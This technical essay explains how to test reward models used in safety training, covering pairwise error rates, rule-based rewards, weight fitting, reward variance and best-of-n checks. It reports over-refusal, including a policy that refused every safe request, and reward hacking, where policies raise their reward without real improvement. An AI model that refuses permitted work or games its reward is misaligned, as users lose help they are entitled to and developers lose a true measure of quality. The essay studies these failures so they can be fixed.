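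Ties complicate the strict version. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a language model to compare answers two at a time. It runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts contradictory judgements as a tie. The correct answer wins the prompt if it beats every other answer, loses if any other answer beats it, and ties otherwise. The same rule would work for scores.

The full target ranking is an even stricter test. Four completions can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of these are correct when the two flawed completions are interchangeable, so a random ranking has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct. This measure and the last row of the table both use the pairs of flawed and disallowed completions that the error rate leaves out. The last row is easier to interpret because a failure there always means that a disallowed completion scored higher than a clumsy refusal.

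Splitting the error rate by the kind of completion that won is just as useful. Three errors on hard refusals give a rate of 0.28% whether the winners were long-winded refusals that narrowly beat a short one or instructions for making a bomb.

Other measures need more data. *RMGAP* checks whether a reward model ranks the answers identically when the prompt is worded in three different ways, since the model can rank the best answer first each time and still order the others differently. Frick and colleagues collect 32 answers per question from the same language model and plot the average quality of the answer the reward model scores highest among the first 2, 3 and so on up to 32. With a good reward model, the curve keeps rising. On programming tasks, the curve for many of the reward models they tested fell at some point, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the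 reward model overrates. A developer could draw the same curve for behaviour rules by sampling completions from the policy and checking how often the top-scoring one is ideal.

### Separate rates for response types and harm categories

Adding up the inferred counts for the largest grader gives 20 errors in 2,309 comparisons, an overall error rate of 0.87%. This is lower than the rate for compliance (1.52%) only because more than half of the comparisons are refusals. The overall rate is therefore misleading for a chatbot whose users mostly ask safe questions, since most of its prompts will be of the type on which the reward does worst. Reporting the three response types separately, as Mu and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *RM-Bench* (2024) also divides its safety section into prompts that a model should answer and prompts it should refuse.

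The categories of harm need the same treatment. Here is an invented result for the four content areas in the example policy:

| Content area | Comparisons | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 450 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Criminal advice | 450 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Erotic content | 240 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| All | 1,200 | 20 | 1.7% |

The overall error rate looks fine, but the reward model scores the wrong completion higher in a quarter of the self-harm comparisons. There are only 60 of these comparisons, but treating them as independent gives an exact interval of 15 to 38%, so chance alone doesn't explain the high rate. Averaging the four rates with equal weight would give 6.6%, which at least looks suspicious. Malik and colleagues average the six parts of RewardBench 2 this way, but the average still hides large differences between parts. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, for example,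 averages 76.7% but scores 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on following precise instructions.

Small categories can also produce false alarms. The example policy has nine classes of request, so 880 test prompts spread evenly would give each class about 98 prompts and 290 comparisons. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in every class, each class would have about three errors on average. But there would be a 50% chance that at least one of the nine had six or more, which would make its error rate look at least twice as high as it is. A developer who finds one poor class should write new prompts for it and test again before changing the reward.

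## Tracing errors to their cause and correcting the reward

An error rate shows how often the reward ranks a worse completion first, but not why. To find the cause, a developer has to read the failed pairs. This doesn't take long with a good grader, since the largest one Mu and colleagues tested left only about 20 failed pairs across all three response types.

### Reading the failed pairs

The developer first checks the labels, because a mislabelled completion looks just like an error in the reward. The developer can then group the remaining failures by response type and by the fault in the completion that scored higher. If a refusal outscored a good answer in 12 of 20 failures, those 12 probably share a cause, whereas 20 failures with unrelated faults are probably noise.

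It also helps to know which part of the reward went wrong. The total reward is a sum, so the gap between two completions is a sum as well:

total gap = reward model's gap + rule-based gap

Each gap is the ideal completion's score minus the other completion's score. The pair fails when the total gap is negative, which requires at least one of the two parts to be negative. Here are four invented failures:

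| Ideal completion | Winner | Reward model's gap | Rule-based gap | Total gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | Bomb recipe | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | weight too small |
| Brief refusal | Sarcastic refusal | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | misread proposition |
| Full answer | Full answer with an insult | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | missing feature |
| Burglar story | Brief refusal | −1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 | unbalanced training data |

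The rule-based reward favours the right completion for the bomb recipe, but the reward model's score outweighs it. For the sarcastic refusal, the reward model ranked the completions correctly and the rules reversed the order. The insult doesn't change the rule-based reward, so probably no feature detects it. Giving the rule-based reward more weight might fix both the bomb recipe and the burglar story. But if the reward model scores refusals above compliant answers on most safe prompts, the underlying fault is in its training data.

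To confirm that the grader misread a completion, the developer can compare its probabilities with their own reading of the text, replace the wrong one with 0 or 1, and recompute the total without changing the weights. If the ideal completion now ranks first, the misreading was enough to cause the error. To fix it, the developer rewords the grader's instructions again, checks them against human-labelled completions, and refits the weights, because the new wording shifts the probabilities across all the data. Better instructions apply to all the data at once, which Mu and colleagues consider an advantage over human labelling.

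Adding more graders may not help if they misread the same things. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that refuse to give correct answers they know because the grader used in training doubted answers of that kind. The fault persisted with a jury of graders that shared this doubt.

A missing feature is easier to fix. Insulting language is one of the 21 propositions but not one of the 13 used in the reward for safe requests. A complete answer that insults the user would lose points only if another feature, such as judgmental language, picked up the insult. To add the feature, the developer asks the grader the existing question about insults for each stored completion to a safe request, then refits. A feature can be any number that depends on the prompt and the completion, so a word count could also be added.

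Mu and colleagues also suggest replacing the weighted sum with a non-linear model if the errors require it. This could help when the value of one trait depends on another. The sum already handles some of these cases, because the class probabilities among its features are products of several propositions.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds a feature to the reward. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of an ordinary reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's score for how severe a refusal is. The severity scale runs from a direct answer to a refusal that scolds the user or blocks even safe, related requests. Averaging fixes the two weights in advance, so the judge's influence depends on how widely each score varies. Fitting the weights to ranked completions avoids having to guess them.

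### Fitting the weights

Take a prompt that calls for a hard refusal. The helpful-only reward model gives the ideal completion 1.0 and the disallowed completion 2.5. The grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.02 for the ideal completion and 0.95 for the other. With a single feature and a weight w, the total rewards are

ideal: 1.0 + 0.02w

disallowed: 2.5 + 0.95w

The ideal completion scores higher if 1.0 + 0.02w > 2.5 + 0.95w, so w must be below −1.5/0.93, or about −1.61. A weight of −1.62 would satisfy this, but the ideal completion would lead by less than 0.01, and a tiny change in either probability could reverse the order.

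The fitting loss from the previous section, known as the hinge loss, therefore asks for a lead of at least 1 point. For this pair it is

max(0, 1 + (2.5 + 0.95w) − (1.0 + 0.02w)) = max(0, 2.5 + 0.93w)

The loss is 2.5 when w is 0 and falls by 0.93 for each point w decreases, reaching its minimum of zero at about −2.69. At that weight, the ideal completion scores 0.95 and the disallowed one −0.06.

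The hinge loss stops falling once the better completion's lead reaches the margin. This is its main difference from the Bradley-Terry loss, which always falls a little more as the lead grows, so the weights could keep growing long after every pair was in the right order. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also pulls every weight towards zero. Both the hinge loss and weight decay keep the rules from outweighing the reward model.

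The fit uses every pair with a definite order, including pairs of two non-ideal completions. To see why, add a judgmental refusal to the example, with a second feature for judgmental language:

| Completion | Reward model | Probability of disallowed content | Probability of judgmental language | Total, weights −2.0 and 0 | Total, weights −3.77 and −0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
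| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Disallowed | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −1.11 |

With a weight of −2.0 on disallowed content and none on judgmental language, the ideal refusal scores higher than the other two completions, so the pairwise error rate is zero. But the disallowed completion still outscores the judgmental refusal. A policy that hadn't yet learned to produce the ideal refusal would get a higher reward for giving the disallowed content than for refusing judgmentally.

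Fitting all three pairs fixes this but requires larger weights. The ideal refusal must score at least 1 point above the judgmental one, which must score at least 1 point above the disallowed completion, so the ideal refusal must be at least 2 points above the disallowed completion. The weight on disallowed content has to go from −2.69 to about −3.77, partly to offset the new penalty on judgmental language, which brings the judgmental refusal's score closer to that of the disallowed completion.

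In practice, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to thousands of pairs at once, running the optimiser for 1,000 steps, by which point the loss had levelled off.

After such a fit, a weight can still be too small for a particular kind of fault. This can happen when the fault is rare in the fitting data, because it then hardly affects the average loss and weight decay can keep the weight small. The developer can add more pairs with that fault or require a larger margin for them.

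The weights may also be out of date. If a newer reward model gave the disallowed completion 4.0 instead of 2.5, a weight of −2.69 would leave that completion half a point ahead of the ideal one, and the weight would have to be −4.30 to meet the margin. The developer therefore has to refit the weights whenever the reward model changes.

A very large weight usually means that the grader can barely tell the completions apart. If its probabilities were 0.50 and 0.60 instead of 0.02 and 0.95, reaching the margin would require a weight of −25. Random variation of 0.05 in one probability would then move the total by 1.25 points, which is more than the margin. Improving the grader's instructions would help more than any change to the weight.

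### How much data to fit on, and a third split

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on all of their training prompts, although about 300 per category were enough for a low error rate. This is plausible because there are few weights to fit. For hard refusals, 300 prompts with five ranked pairs each provide 1,500 comparisons for only 20 features.

The final test wasn't fully independent of the fitting, because Mu and colleagues used the test-set error rate to choose the weight decay of 0.05. They also tried a few learning rates, which made little difference to the final error rate.

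In principle, choosing the version that makes the fewest errors on a test set makes the reported error rate too low, because that version wins partly by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, on 1,050 comparisons. Each version would make 10 or 11 errors on average. If the errors were independent between versions, the luckiest would make about six, and the developer would report 0.6%. Real versions score the same completions and share most of their errors, so the effect is smaller.

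Mu and colleagues recommend using errors on held-out completions to decide whether to add features or change the model. This is good advice, but once those errors guide changes, the held-out set is no longer an independent test. A developer who sees 16 errors on safe requests and adds a feature for each could bring the count to zero without improving the reward much on new prompts.

The developer splits the prompts into three sets, fitting the weights on the first and using the second, the development set, to choose the weight decay and examine failures. The developer scores the third set only once, when the reward is finished. If someone changes the reward in response to failures in the third set, that set becomes another development set, and the final measurement needs new prompts.

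Mu and colleagues had enough prompts for this, even for soft refusals. They had 562 soft-refusal prompts, so fitting on 300 would have left 262 for development and testing.

### The policy that refused every safe request

Better features and weights can't fully make up for a reward model with bad training data. The clearest example is Mu and colleagues' human-data baseline. Its first policy got a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Any policy that never answers would get the same safety score.

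The error came from the comparison data, where only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal as a negative example. By the human labels, the training data had 2,679 safe prompts and 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal. If each prompt that called for a hard refusal had one good refusal, and 893 safe prompts had one bad refusal each, the ratio of good to bad refusals would be exactly the reported three to one.

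Checking individual labels wouldn't have revealed this, because every label could have been correct. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough, presumably because the other 99% contained little information about refusals.

Mu and colleagues found that the reward model gave refusals and helpful answers almost the same average score on safe prompts, which they say made the reward easier to exploit. A near tie doesn't fully explain a policy that always refuses, since equal scores should leave the odds between two completions unchanged. Refusals may have scored higher on many individual prompts. The policy may also have learned to refuse on unsafe prompts, where refusing raised its reward, and then done the same on safe ones, where refusing barely lowered it.

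The fix added refusals, drawn from a hand-written list of about 50, to the data for safe prompts. It only partly worked. Human evaluators found that the retrained policy still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for the policy trained only for helpfulness.

Adding the rule-based reward to the repaired reward model cut over-refusal by a further 16 percentage points in a smaller policy. A rule-based reward penalises each refusal of a safe prompt when the policy produces it, so it doesn't depend on the balance of old comparisons.

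A ranking test could have exposed the fault before the first PPO run. Mu and colleagues compared average scores afterwards, but that comparison didn't need a trained policy. If the score gaps between answers and refusals were spread evenly around a value near zero, refusals would have won almost half of the comparisons. Fifty safe prompts, each with a good answer and a refusal, would have been plenty. With a true error rate of 40%, the chance of seeing fewer than ten errors in 50 comparisons is below 1 in 1,000.

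The problem would have been harder to see, however, if the developer had used held-out annotator data as the test completions. Of the 316 safe test prompts, about 105 would have included a refusal. If refusals won half the time and the reward model made no other mistakes, there would be about 53 errors in 948 comparisons, or 5.6%. Over all 880 test prompts, the error rate would be 2.0%, which looks harmless. The developer would have to sort the errors by fault to see that refusals of safe prompts were winning half of their comparisons.

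After a repair like this one, the test should use refusals that weren't on the list of 50. The reward model might have learned to penalise only those phrases and still give high scores to refusals that are worded differently.

Developers no longer have to write all of these pairs themselves. Each safe prompt in *RM-Bench*, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, comes with a detailed answer as the better completion and a refusal as the worse one. Lambert and colleagues recommend RewardBench as a quick check of a model's safety behaviour for the same reason. They also found direct evidence that training data affects scores on such tests. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr differed only in how the comparison data had been filtered, yet one scored 74.3% on safety and the other 61.0%. They attribute the difference to the removal of refusals from the data.

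### Finding an imbalance in the data

The same kind of fault can arise with any trait that is more common in the preferred completions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such traits in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used dataset. When only one answer in a pair had the trait, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time.

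A count shows only that a reward model could have learned a shortcut. To test whether the models had, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one trait, then compared the reward models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The slight imbalance in jargon in the data had apparently become a strong preference, though the correlation can't prove that the data caused it.

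Their fix resembles the list of refusals. They took pairs in which neither answer had the trait, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and added the rewritten version to the training data as another rejected answer. Across five traits, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points).

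But the repair overcorrected on traits that the reward models had not been overrating. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Adding bad refusals to safe prompts could similarly lead a reward model to undervalue refusals in general. After such a repair, a developer should rerun the whole ranking test, including the prompts that call for refusal.

Over-refusal can also have a cause that rebalancing won't remove. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces it to pretraining, where language models learn to treat prompts that only seem toxic as similar to truly toxic ones. Training a model to refuse the toxic prompts then makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. The experiments covered only policy models of limited size, but a reward model built from a language model could have the same problem.

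The pattern of errors should help distinguish the two causes. Unbalanced data would raise the scores of refusals on all safe prompts, including a request for a soup recipe, whereas misplaced similarity would raise them mainly on prompts with alarming words. If the cause is misplaced similarity, the most useful additions to the training data are prompts that sound alike but need opposite treatment, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a neighbour.

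## Faults that a low error rate can hide

The pairwise error rate checks only whether the ideal completion outscores the other completions written for its prompt. A reward can pass that check on every prompt and still train a bad policy. Suppose a starting policy responds to some prompt with an ideal completion 10% of the time, a flawed one 60% of the time and a disallowed one 30% of the time. Every completion in a tier gets the same reward, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. In the best possible policy, each tier's share is proportional to its starting share times e^(r/β):

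| Rewards for ideal, flawed, disallowed | Error rate | Ideal | Flawed | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0% | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| 0, −0.2, −0.1 | 0% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| 0, −0.01, −0.02 | 0% | 11% | 61% | 28% |
| 0, −1, −2 | 0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For the rewards 0, −0.1 and −0.2, the three products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.100, 0.6 × e^(−1) = 0.221 and 0.3 × e^(−2) = 0.041. Dividing each product by their sum gives the shares. All four rewards put the ideal completion first, so the ranking test doesn't distinguish them, but they lead to very different policies.

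### The order below the ideal completion

Swapping the rewards for flawed and disallowed completions raises the trained policy's disallowed share from 11% to 38%. The policy started at 30%, so training with the swapped rewards makes it more dangerous. The ideal share also rises, from 28% to 34%, because the swap penalises flawed completions, which were the most common. A developer who measured only the ideal share would therefore prefer the worse reward.

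The order of flawed and disallowed completions matters most early in training, when the policy rarely produces an ideal one. Some algorithms sample two completions per prompt and reinforce the one that scores higher. With the starting shares above, 18% of these pairs compare an ideal completion with a worse one, and 36% compare a flawed completion with a disallowed one. The error rate covers only the first kind of pair.

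Wide gaps between rewards make their order matter less at the theoretical end point of training. If ideal, flawed and disallowed completions get rewards of 0, −2 and −1, disallowed completions outscore flawed ones, but ideal completions still make up more than 99.9% of the output at that point. Real training stops well short of it, so a developer shouldn't rely on wide gaps to make up for a wrong order.

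The simplest fix is to count the missing pairs, which needs no new scoring because the completions already have scores. With two such pairs per prompt, the 422 hard-refusal test prompts of Mu and colleagues would provide up to 844 extra comparisons. If the reward ranked them all correctly, the upper limit on the true error rate would be about 0.4% by the rule of three, assuming the comparisons are independent.

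These pairs should have their own error rate. If the reward misranked 5% of them and no other pairs, adding them to the 1,266 comparisons with the ideal completion would lower the combined error rate to 2%.

The order of flawed completions also matters for safe requests, even though these usually have no disallowed completion. A partial answer and a refusal are both flawed, and if the target ranking treats them as tied, the test doesn't check which one the reward model scores higher. If it scores the refusal higher, a policy that can't yet give a complete answer will learn to refuse. Ranking the partial answer above the refusal in the target would reveal this error.

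### The size of the gaps

Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the share of ideal completions from 28% to over 99.9%. Dividing them by ten instead lowers it to 11%, so the policy would barely learn anything. Neither change affects the ranking. The best policy depends on r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on it as dividing β by ten.

Mu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained one policy with their hand-set class weights, which run from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and another with ten times those weights. Here are the results for their medium-sized policies, with two other runs for comparison:

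| Rule-based reward | Hard refusals in ideal style | Completions without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Hand-set weights, scale 1 | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set weights, scale 10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Fitted weights | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The headings of the last two columns are swapped here, assuming that the paper's table of raw results has them the wrong way round. With the printed headings, the policy trained on human safety data would almost never over-refuse and would often write unsafe content, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The discussion of the hand-set weights also fits only if the headings are swapped. The refusal-style column doesn't have this problem.

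At scale 1, the rules already prevent most of the disallowed content but hardly improve the style. This may be because the weights give an ideal completion 2 points more than a disallowed one, but only 2/3 of a point more than a refusal with imperfect style.

Those 2/3 of a point may not have been enough to rank the ideal refusal first. After the policy had learned to imitate ideal completions, 56.2% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward model and no rules then reduced this to zero, so that reward model apparently scored other kinds of refusal higher. Suppose it scored a chatty refusal 1 point higher than a brief one. The brief refusal's total reward would then be 1/3 of a point lower than the chatty one's at scale 1, but 5 2/3 points higher at scale 10.

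The experiment therefore mixes two effects. Multiplying only the rule-based part of the reward can change how completions rank, whereas multiplying the total reward can't. Some of the improvement in style probably came from correcting the order and some from widening the gaps between rewards. The change also raised refusals of safe requests from 9.7% to 12.3%.

A developer can check the score gaps by dividing each one by β. Raising a completion from 10% to 90% of the policy's output multiplies its odds by 81. If all the other completions have the same score, this takes a lead of β × ln 81, or about 4.4β, which is 0.44 points when β is 0.1. A lead of 0.3β multiplies the odds by only 1.35.

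The average gap isn't enough, because the gap could be 20β on most prompts and 0.1β on the rest. It's better to list the smallest tenth of the gaps for each response type and read those pairs. If the gaps are small everywhere, the developer can lower β, but this also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence. If they are small only for certain faults, the developer needs to increase the margin or the weight for those faults.

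### Low variance across the policy's own completions

Even a wide gap between written completions doesn't help if the policy's own completions all get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues study this using reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's completions for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled completions.

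To see why it matters, treat each tier as a single completion whose probability the policy can adjust separately. The push that training gives each completion, leaving out the KL penalty, is then

probability of the completion × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

With rewards of 0, −1 and −2 for ideal, flawed and disallowed completions, the starting policy from the table has an average reward of −1.2 and a reward variance of 0.36. The ideal completion gets an upward push of 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. Another policy might give a flawed completion 99% of the time, and ideal and disallowed completions 0.5% of the time each. Its average reward is −1 and its reward variance is 0.01. The push on the ideal completion is then 0.005, 24 times smaller, and the flawed completion gets no push because its reward is exactly average. The reward and its error rate are the same in both cases.

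Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time it takes for the policy's average reward on a prompt to rise by an amount γ is at least

C / V^(1/3), where C = min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8L²J²)

L is the maximum length of a completion in tokens, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters during training. The result applies to language models in general, with rewards scaled between −1 and 1, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. It holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat and its slope can't steepen quickly.

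The bound is very loose. With completions of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2 million, so the guaranteed minimum time is tiny. The bound is useful for showing how that minimum depends on the variance. It's only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

Two further theorems deal with accuracy. They assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible completion:

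- **Accuracy doesn't determine speed.** For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise as slowly as you like, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise quickly. The accurate one ranks everything correctly but squeezes all its rewards into an interval of width 1/T. The training time then grows at least in proportion to T.
- **The best reward model depends on the policy.** Suppose one reward model gives a high score to a single good completion and the same low score to everything else, and a second does this with a different good completion. Each works well for policies that already produce its favourite fairly often. For policies that almost never do, it can be arbitrarily slow.

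The inaccurate reward model in the first theorem would do well on Mu and colleagues' test. It scores one good completion far above the rest and ranks the others in the wrong order. If that completion is the ideal one, the pairwise error rate is zero. Razin and colleagues call the model inaccurate because they count every pair, and with thousands of possible completions, hardly any pairs include the ideal one. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, and Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accurate reward models are bad for training.

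In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM choosing the better answer in each pair. They made a sixth by taking ArmoRM itself and multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the order but removes almost all the variance there. All the rewards were put on a common scale:

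| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
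| ArmoRM unchanged (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a learned reward model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

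After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on dataset answers correlated at −0.51 with the increase in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of that increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations appear to rest on six reward models, one of which was designed to fail. On half of the prompts, the squeezed model gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, so its slow progress isn't surprising. The correlation between variance and the increase in true reward was also much weaker in variations on the experiment: 0.41 with a smaller policy, 0.26 when that policy had first learned from UltraFeedback answers, and 0.39 with a different true reward. Variance predicted how fast the training reward would rise better than it predicted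 whether the answers would improve.

A second experiment tested four public reward models on several policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scores only 74.5 on RewardBench, was the best for one version of Llama-3.2-1B but the worst for the instruction-tuned version. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 90.9, was the best for the instruction-tuned version. No single reward model was best for every policy, though some of the differences were small.

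Before training, a developer can measure reward variance by sampling completions from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with 10 completions each. The meaning of a low value depends on the completions. If all ten are ideal, there is nothing left to learn. If all ten have the same fault, the reward may be fine, and the policy first needs to see ideal completions. If they clearly differ in quality but get almost equal scores, the fault is in the reward.

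Imitation training before reinforcement learning helps with the second case. When Mu and colleagues didn't first train the model to imitate ideal completions, the share of hard refusals in ideal style after reinforcement learning was 61.7% instead of 76.7%. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that variance caused the difference.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't reliably fix low variance. When the true slope is close to zero, sampling noise can dominate the estimated slope, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the slope. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling didn't change the trends. They suggest training the reward model to leave larger margins, or combining more careful scaling with more samples per prompt.

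### Completions missing from the test

A ranking test can miss errors on kinds of completions it doesn't include. In the table of reward models above, the model trained without any policy answers was the most accurate of the five learned models on dataset answers, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's own answers, at 58.7%. The model trained entirely on policy answers was the most accurate on those and the least accurate on dataset answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's answers worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without improving.

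Two of the public reward models provide an even clearer example. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B:

| Measure | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dataset answers | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 72.0% | 64.3% |
| Increase in the reward used for training | 0.331 | 0.583 |
| Increase in the true reward | 0.140 | 0.094 |

The two reward models look equally good on dataset answers. But RM-Gemma-2B was considerably less accurate on the policy's own answers, and training with it raised its own score more and the true reward less than training with the other model did. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises without a matching gain in quality. With Llama-3.2-3B, RM-Gemma-2B's own score rose by 0.870, compared with 0.415 for the other reward model, but the true reward rose by about the same amount with both (0.243 and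 0.248).

Fixed tests can still be useful here. RewardBench gives these two models very different scores, 88.4 and 65.4. But a developer can't know in advance whether a given set of written completions tests for the weaknesses that the policy will find.

Some of those weaknesses are superficial. Malik and colleagues describe reward models as surprisingly brittle, citing *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests them on changes such as typos. Jargon and vagueness also misled the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. A test with one version of each completion will miss these weaknesses. Suppose a short refusal scores 0.3 points higher than a sarcastic one, but changing the punctuation can move a score by 0.5. The test counts the pair as correct, but during training the policy can happen to produce the punctuation that reverses the ranking.

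A developer can check whether a ranking depends on details that the rules don't mention, such as punctuation, typos or the exact words of the apology. This involves writing, say, four harmless variants of both the ideal and the flawed completion that differ in these details, then comparing each ideal variant with each flawed one, which gives 16 pairs. Any pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order is an error, even if the model ranked the original pair correctly.

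A fault that the rules don't cover is harder to find, because the rules supply both the test completions and the features of the reward. One example is a hotline number for the wrong country. The rules of Mu and colleagues would usually catch it in a soft refusal, where they discourage links and other resources. But the reward for safe requests has no feature for resources. A user in India might ask for a summary of an article about suicide rates and get a good summary that ends with a US hotline number. If the test set has no such completion either, the error rate will be the same whether or not the reward favours the number.

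The best remedy is to repeat the test on completions from the starting policy. For each prompt, the developer samples a completion without applying the grader's filter, labels it and checks whether it wrongly outscores the written ideal completion. People should read at least some of the sampled completions with an open question in mind, such as "What is wrong with this answer?", instead of only going through the list of propositions.

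Ordinary samples mostly show common faults. To find rare ones that the reward favours, the developer can sample n completions per prompt and read only the one with the highest reward, known as the best of n. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers contain the wrong hotline number, independently of one another, and the reward always scores those answers above the rest. The fault then appears in the winning answer whenever at least one of the n answers has it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

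| Answers sampled per prompt | Winning answers with the wrong number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

A developer who read one ordinary answer to each of 200 prompts would find about 4 wrong numbers and might dismiss them. If the developer instead read the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt, there would be about 145. If the reward ignored the wrong number, the share of answers containing it would stay at 2% however many were sampled, and if the reward penalised it, the share would fall. Comparing the winners with ordinary samples shows which faults the reward encourages, including faults that nobody thought to list. The developer has to score 12,800 answers but read only 400.

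The best-of-n check uses only the order of the rewards, so it can't detect gaps between rewards that are too small. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of n, however little its scores vary.

Choosing the best of 64 completions also applies much less pressure than training can, because it makes any particular completion at most 64 times as likely. With β at 0.1, a 1-point lead multiplies a completion's odds by about 22,000 at the end point of training. A fault that appears in one answer in 100,000 would appear in fewer than one in 1,500 selected answers, so the developer would probably miss it, but training could still make it common. Repeating the check on saved checkpoints during training can catch such a fault once the policy starts producing it more often.

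## How well ranking accuracy predicts the trained model's behaviour

A low error rate matters only if reward models that do well on the test also train better policies. Researchers can check this by training a policy with each of several reward models and comparing the results with the reward models' accuracy. Each data point requires a training run, so such studies are few and small, and most cover general chat rather than refusals.

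### The trained policies of Mu and colleagues

Mu and colleagues trained three large policies, and members of their team rated the completions blind. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations and from XSTest:

| Training | Completions without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7% |
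| Rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, 2ab/(a + b), so it's high only if both are high. The policy trained with rules wrote less than half as much disallowed content as the helpful-only policy, and refused about one more safe request per hundred. Its F1 score is clearly higher than that of the policy trained on human data. It also scored 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only policy, but the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, so that difference could be due to chance.

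These percentages come from small counts. They and their standard errors are consistent with 330 completions per policy, 268 of them responses to safe requests. On those totals, the three policies would have refused 5, 41 and 8 of the safe requests, and 21, 0 and 9 of their 330 completions would have contained disallowed content. That leaves only about 62 prompts that called for a refusal. If all the disallowed content came in answer to those prompts, the helpful-only policy produced it about a third of the time and the rule-based policy about one time in seven. The rule-based policy's score of 97.27% makes it look safer than that because most of the prompts were harmless.

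In the ranking test, adding the rules greatly reduced the error rate for all three response types. After training, behaviour improved accordingly for refusals but not for safe requests. In the medium-sized runs compared earlier, the policy trained with the rules refused 6.3% of safe requests and the one trained without them refused 4.4%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it shows no sign of the improvement that the lower error rate had suggested. Perhaps few of the helpful-only reward model's errors on safe requests involved refusals. A reward model can misrank incomplete answers or needless references to a policy and still score refusals low enough to discourage them.

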